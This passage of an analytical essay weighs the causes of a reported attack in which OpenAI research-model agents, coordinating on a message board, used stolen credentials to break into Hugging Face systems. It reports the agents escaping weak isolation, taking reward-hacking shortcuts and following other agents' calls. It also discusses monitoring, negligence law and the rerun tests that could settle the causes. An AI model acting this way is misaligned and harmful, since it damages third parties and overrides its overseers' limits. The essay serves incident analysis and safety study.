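Weak isolation passes easily, since agents with no route to the internet could not have reached Hugging Face. Communication probably passes too. One agent found the credentials after another had asked for them on the board, and others built on that agent's discoveries. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together achieved things that even a very long-lived agent would probably not have managed alone, but say it is hard to be sure without further experiments.

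More than 90% of the agents already active on the board joined the attack, which suggests that the board strongly influenced them. But the agents that used the board may have been the ones most inclined to break rules, which could explain some of that figure. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, only 6% ever used the board. A few agents read the messages, recognised the attack as wrong and declined to take part.

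Whether monitoring would have prevented the attack is less certain than OpenAI's test suggests, because an alert helps only if somebody acts on it. Suppose there was a 95% chance that the monitors would have raised an alarm in time and a 60% chance that staff would then have stopped the tests. The probability of preventing the attack would be 57%. If the chance of staff stopping the tests was 50%, it would be 47.5%. The lower figure could be right, given what staff decided on 27 June.

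Nobody can responsibly quantify the effect of training. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined the attack, so the research model's particular training was not necessary for an agent to take part, but Sol's training may have rewarded similar shortcuts. A court that required a probability above 50% would probably have to find that training was not proved to be a cause, even though OpenAI emphasises the resulting behaviour more than almost anything else.

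### What a graded finding would say

A safety investigator using the ATSB's scale could confidently list weak isolation as a contributing factor, and would probably add the unsolved tasks and the communication between agents. The investigator might also count training as a factor, because the link-by-link method would only require finding that rewarding shortcuts probably strengthened the agents' tendency to take them. That finding would fit OpenAI's records and the way reinforcement learning normally works. The investigator would grade the effect of training on the break-in itself as "undetermined". A report that gave both grades would be more informative than the phrase "a primary driver".

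Missing monitoring, at 57%, would fall short of the ATSB's 66% threshold, but that would not justify leaving the monitors off. OpenAI has sensibly acted on all six causes without waiting to rank them. It is tightening isolation, monitoring more tests, clarifying who can stop a run, and training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unknown agents.

The quality of the evidence should be graded separately. Neither report describes the kind of sealed record that *HANSARD* requires, so under its rules most of the findings would count only as hypotheses. That seems too strict for the main events, which OpenAI and Hugging Face could check against each other's records. For example, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, both companies had found the same stolen credentials. It is reasonable to treat findings about the agents' motives as hypotheses, because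 there is no such check for them.

### Whether a court would have to choose

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for the cost of the attack, a court could group the causes by who was responsible for them. OpenAI trained the models, chose the tasks, built the test environment, left the monitors off and continued after the warnings, so it was responsible for whichever of the six causes mattered most. The court could therefore find that OpenAI had caused the harm without deciding how much reward hacking had contributed.

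The package service and Hugging Face's own systems had undiscovered flaws, and some users had left their credentials exposed. These were additional causes of the incident, not alternatives to OpenAI's conduct. They might reduce the damages or bring in other defendants.

In a negligence claim, Hugging Face would still have to prove that a careless act or omission had made a difference to the outcome. It might do best to focus on the decision to resume the tests on 7 July, because the agents that attacked it did not start running until then. Causation would be easy to prove, and the parties would argue over whether the decision was careless. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage did not grasp the significance of the message board. Hugging Face could reply that other staff had seen the signs in May and June and should have told those leaders.

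It might also try to rely on the accident itself as evidence of negligence, as the claimant did in *Byrne v Boadle*. OpenAI controlled the agents much as the merchant controlled the barrel. But OpenAI describes this as the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an unauthorised attack, so a judge would have little basis for saying that such attacks ordinarily involve negligence.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Whether OpenAI acted with malice could matter a great deal in a criminal case, but a negligence claim does not depend on it.

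### The evidence that would separate the rest

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, criticises OpenAI's technical report for leaving out the agents' exact instructions. OpenAI did not answer her questions about them. She also found the report less technical than Hugging Face's, with no code and none of the agents' actual messages. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that other methods would fail. The full wording still matters because OpenAI's test suggests that instructions and surrounding software can greatly reduce this behaviour.

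It would also help to know how many agents OpenAI launched on each model. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. If it also accounted for 95% of the agents launched with similar tasks and budgets, agents on the two models were equally likely to join, and the research model's special training would look less important. If it accounted for half, its agents were 19 times as likely to join as Sol's.

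The best evidence would come from rerunning the agents in a sealed environment with an imitation of Hugging Face. Investigators could compare the final research model with a version saved before the shortcuts became common. They could give each version an unsolvable task, with or without a way to report it as broken, and with or without messages from other agents. Running each of these eight conditions 200 times would take 1,600 runs. If training was decisive, the earlier version should seldom try to break out under any condition. If the tasks were decisive, giving both versions a way to report them should stop the attempts. The investigators should count attempts rather than successes, since the earlier version might fail only because it was less skilled. In further runs, they could tell the agents exactly how the grader worked.

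Such tests need the research model, which OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI says that even its own researchers cannot use it. This is a sensible precaution, since the model helped break into another company. But OpenAI has kept the saved versions in restricted storage, so a regulator or court could still ask for the tests.
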